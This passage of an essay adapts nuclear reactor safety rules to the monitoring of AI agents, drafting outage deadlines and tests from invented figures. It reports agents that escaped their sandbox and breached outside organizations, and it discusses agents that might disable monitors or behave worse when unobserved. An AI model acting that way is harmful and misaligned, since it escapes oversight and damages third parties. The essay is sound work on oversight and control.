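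Jackson and her colleagues propose calculating that probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a few possible states and a table that gives the probability of each state, depending on the states of the variables that point to it. When new evidence changes one variable, a program recalculates the probabilities of the others.

The paper's example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails. In one experiment it cites, 54% of people clicked on the links in messages produced by an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. Suppose, with invented figures for everything else, that:

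- attackers use AI for half their messages;
- email filters stop 90% of ordinary phishing messages but only 70% of AI-written ones.

The chance that a message succeeds is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.54, or about 8.7%. Without AI it would be 1.2%. If better filters stopped 90% of both kinds of message, the 8.7% would fall to 3.3%. The network shows which assumption matters most, and anyone who disagrees with the 70% figure can change it and see the effect.

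Jackson and her colleagues illustrate the method but do not calculate a risk. They say researchers have no standard way to turn test scores into probabilities, and no data on intolerable risks against which to validate a network. They suggest indirect checks, such as testing whether a network would have predicted a known attack from the information available beforehand.

The numbers come from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the French non-profit SaferAI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, using the formula:

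expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They estimated the chance of success by dividing each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplying the probabilities of completing each step. Small improvements at each step compound. If an attack has four steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all four roughly doubles, from 6% to 13%.

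For ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated each factor at several levels of AI ability, discussed their answers and then estimated again. Each level corresponded to the hardest task an AI system could solve on one of two standard hacking tests. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. That was too expensive to repeat for every scenario, so for the other eight the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts.

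In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another reason is that these experts gave ranges that were too narrow and left out some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average.

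The estimates also varied widely. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups largely agreed on probabilities but not on quantities, such as the number of attackers. One human expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it.

Multiplying the formula's four factors makes this worse. If each could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16 when all the errors go the same way, and would typically be off by a factor of about four when they are independent. If a regulator prohibited models from tripling the expected damage, the same model might therefore pass with one panel of experts and fail with another. Murray and his colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI says it has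 not yet checked the numbers against real incidents.

A commenter on the LessWrong post, addressed as Fabien, doubts that the detailed method improves on asking experts directly how much damage a model will do. He points out that profitable attacks attract more attackers and that companies spend more on defence when their losses grow. In the risk model, however, the factors are independent and defences are fixed. He also argues that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, their disagreement may only be hidden in the model. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier and that separate estimates show where the risk comes from. It accepts most of the limitations and wants to try both methods and compare them.

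Fabien is probably right about the total. A reactor's risk assessment can draw on decades of records of pumps and generators, and the equipment does not change its behaviour when a pipe breaks. But the detailed version is more useful to a regulator, because a company that wants to relax a limit would have to state which assumption had changed. The Reactor Safety Study had much the same value, although SaferAI's post reports that one of the study's technical advisers asked before it began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

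### Prohibiting events

A limit on events is the easiest to write. For example, a regulator could prohibit a developer's agents from gaining access to any outside computer system without its owner's permission. This limit would apply whatever the agent or its developer believed, which matters because some of the models that broke into real organizations in 2026 were supposed to be attacking practice targets.

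Such a limit doesn't require a theory of how capable the model is. It resembles a reactor's safety limit, and a developer that exceeded it could likewise need the regulator's permission to restart.

A prohibition on events works only if someone detects the violations. OpenAI could warn more than 100 organizations because it had reviewed its agents' past activity. A company that had not done that review would have had nothing to report. Davis-Besse likewise exceeded an exact limit of zero leakage without anyone knowing. The prohibition therefore needs a duty to search the records, or it will penalize the companies that check most carefully.

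Limits on earlier events would give more warning. In July, agents left their sandbox more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, so a prohibition on leaving the sandbox could have stopped them before they harmed anyone outside OpenAI. But earlier events are more common and more often harmless, and a rule that stopped all work whenever an agent tested its sandbox would probably not last long.

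Even an absence of events is weak evidence if the events are rare. If nothing has happened in n sessions, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day would need 300 days (3 million sessions) without a serious incident to show that the rate is below one in a million, and it would probably have replaced the model by then.

### A limiting condition for monitoring agents

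None of these methods is good enough alone, but they can supply different parts of one specification. The draft below covers monitoring of AI agents inside a company, because monitoring, like a diesel generator, is protective equipment that can fail while everything else keeps running. OpenAI already monitors every internal deployment in which its models use tools.

The last column shows the basis for each entry. "Derived" means it follows from a calculation, "measured" means tests or records determine it, and "judged" means somebody has to choose it.

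| Part | Draft text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting condition | Monitoring must be operable for every internal agent session. | Judged |
| Meaning of "operable" | The monitor receives the full record of each session as it happens, catches at least 90% of staged incidents, and alerts someone who can stop the session. | The 90% is judged; whether the monitor achieves it is measured |
| Applicability | Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools inside the company, including in training and tests. | Judged |
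| Action A: monitoring fails and staff know why | Within 15 minutes, check that the system is still saving session records and that the network blocks work. Restore monitoring within 2 hours. | 15 minutes judged; 2 hours derived from invented figures |
| Action B: staff do not know why after 15 minutes | Stop the affected sessions immediately. | Judged |
| Action C: monitoring and record-keeping both fail | Stop the affected sessions immediately. | Judged |
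| Action D: staff miss a deadline, or no other action fits | Stop the affected sessions within 15 minutes and preserve the records. | Judged |
| Test 1 | Every 10 minutes, send a harmless test alert through the whole system. | Derived from the same invented figures |
| Test 2 | Every week, and before a new model or monitor enters use, stage 29 new incidents. The monitor must catch them all. | 29 derived; result measured; weekly interval judged |
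| Test 3 | Every 30 days, stop a group of live sessions to show that the stop command works. | Interval judged; result measured |
| Return to normal | Run the restored monitor over everything recorded during the outage. | Judged |

Most of these entries have a counterpart in a reactor licence. The checks in Action A correspond to the rule that, when a generator breaks, operators confirm that the grid connections work. Action D is the catch-all rule, and Test 3 covers the kind of fault that OpenAI discovered in September when its kill switch failed. Applicability uses the capability level from OpenAI's August monitoring rule, but a compute threshold could also work.

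The last entry has no nuclear counterpart. After an outage, a company can replay the records and find an incident that nobody saw, provided that the agents could not alter them. This does not prevent the harm, but it may shorten the delay before somebody responds.

### Calculating the deadline

The two-hour deadline comes from the NRC's method for generators, with serious incidents in place of core damage:

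deadline = accepted risk ÷ (sessions per day × serious incidents per session × share that monitoring stops)

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that:

- the company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day;
- without monitoring, one session in a million would lead to a serious incident;
- monitoring stops 90% of those incidents;
- the company accepts an added 0.001 expected incidents per outage.

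The company would expect 0.01 serious incidents a day without monitoring and 0.001 with it. An outage therefore adds 0.009 expected incidents a day, so the company reaches its budget of 0.001 after about a ninth of a day, or 2.7 hours. The draft rounds this down to two hours, following the NRC's preference for customary lengths.

The same figures can be used to set the test interval. If staff tested the monitor every 12 hours, as often as reactor operators check their accumulators, a fault would go unnoticed for six hours on average. That would add about 0.002 expected incidents, twice the budget, before the time allowed for repair began. An automatic test every ten minutes would cut the average delay to five minutes and use about 3% of the budget.

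The incident rate is the weakest input. If it could be ten times higher or lower than one in a million, the deadline could be anywhere from 16 minutes to 27 hours. The deadline should be based on the average of the possible rates rather than the middle one. If the low, middle and high rates are equally likely, their average is 3.7 in a million, pulled up by the highest, and the deadline is about 43 minutes. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore a reason to shorten the deadline.

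The allowed outage depends as much on the budget as on the rate. In the generator example, the NRC's guideline of 10⁻⁶ was 5% of the plant's yearly risk of core damage. With monitoring working perfectly, the AI company would expect 0.365 serious incidents a year, or about one every three years. A budget of 5% of that figure would allow an outage of about two days instead of 2.7 hours.

It would be better to reduce the yearly figure, since a serious incident every three years is hard to accept and a strict deadline for outages would barely change that rate. The calculation at least makes this visible. A company that only had a rule about restoring the monitor might never ask how much risk remained while the monitor was working.

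### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that an outage does not affect how often incidents begin. This is a good assumption for a generator, because a broken generator doesn't make the grid more likely to fail. But an AI agent may act differently when nobody is monitoring it. If agents were ten times as likely to cause a serious incident during an outage, the added risk would be about 0.099 a day and the deadline would fall from 2.7 hours to about 15 minutes. If they were a hundred times as likely, the deadline would be less than two minutes.

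This matters only if agents can tell that monitoring has stopped, so a company should hide the monitor's status from them. It could also try to measure the effect by falsely telling some agents in a sealed environment that monitoring is off and comparing their behaviour with that of the rest. Agents that suspected a test might behave well in both groups, so a small difference would not be very reassuring.

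An agent might also cause the outage, perhaps through a flaw like the one METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. An unexplained monitoring outage may therefore mean that an incident is already under way, so Action B gives staff only 15 minutes to find the cause. The NRC has a milder version of this rule for generator failures that might share a cause.

Agents might not act independently either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An average of one incident per million sessions could describe a model that is harmless for months and then fails in hundreds of sessions at once. The average would be correct, but the deadline would be far too long on the day of those failures.

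Finally, the figures go out of date when a company switches models. A diesel generator installed in the 1980s is much the same machine today, so each year's tests add to the record. A new AI model may have a different incident rate and a different chance of getting past the monitor, and the company would at first have little direct evidence about either.

### Starting with judgement

Supporters of AI limits can reply that the AEC's staff also chose the 72-hour deadline for reactors by judgement, and that 33 years passed before the NRC let companies calculate deadlines from a plant's condition. Nobody concluded in the meantime that operators should have no deadline. By the same reasoning, a two-hour deadline set by judgement should be acceptable for a monitor.

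This reply is a good argument for writing the rule, because with a deadline set by judgment, staff still know in advance what they must do. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such rule on 27 June when they let the test continue. As with the AEC's deadlines, the draft's ranking is easier to defend than its exact times. An unexplained failure is worse than an explained one, and losing the records as well is worse still.

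The reply is weaker as a defence of any particular number. The AEC was judging equipment that would stay in service for decades, so later engineers could check its choice against a growing record. An AI company may replace its model before learning whether two hours was reasonable.

However, AI companies can collect some kinds of evidence much faster. A generator tested once a month takes about eight years to reach 100 starts, whereas the company in the example runs 10,000 sessions a day. If agents test the limits of their sandboxes once in every 1,000 sessions, the company will record about 100 cases in ten days, enough to know the rate to within about 20%. It would then have to judge only how many of those cases would have become serious.

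An AI company also loses less by stopping. A reactor shutdown disturbs the plant and costs days of revenue, while a training run can usually resume from a saved copy. An AI company can therefore start with a deadline near the short end of the range, such as 15 minutes, and lengthen it as evidence accumulates. Agents that defend the company's own systems would be the main exception, since they might need a backup monitor instead of an order to stop.

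The deadline should return to the short end with every new model. If the company replaces its model every four months, it will run about 1.2 million sessions with each one. If there were no serious attempts in those sessions, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 2.5 per million sessions. With the other invented figures unchanged, that would support a deadline of about an hour, but the company would not have this evidence until the next model was arriving.
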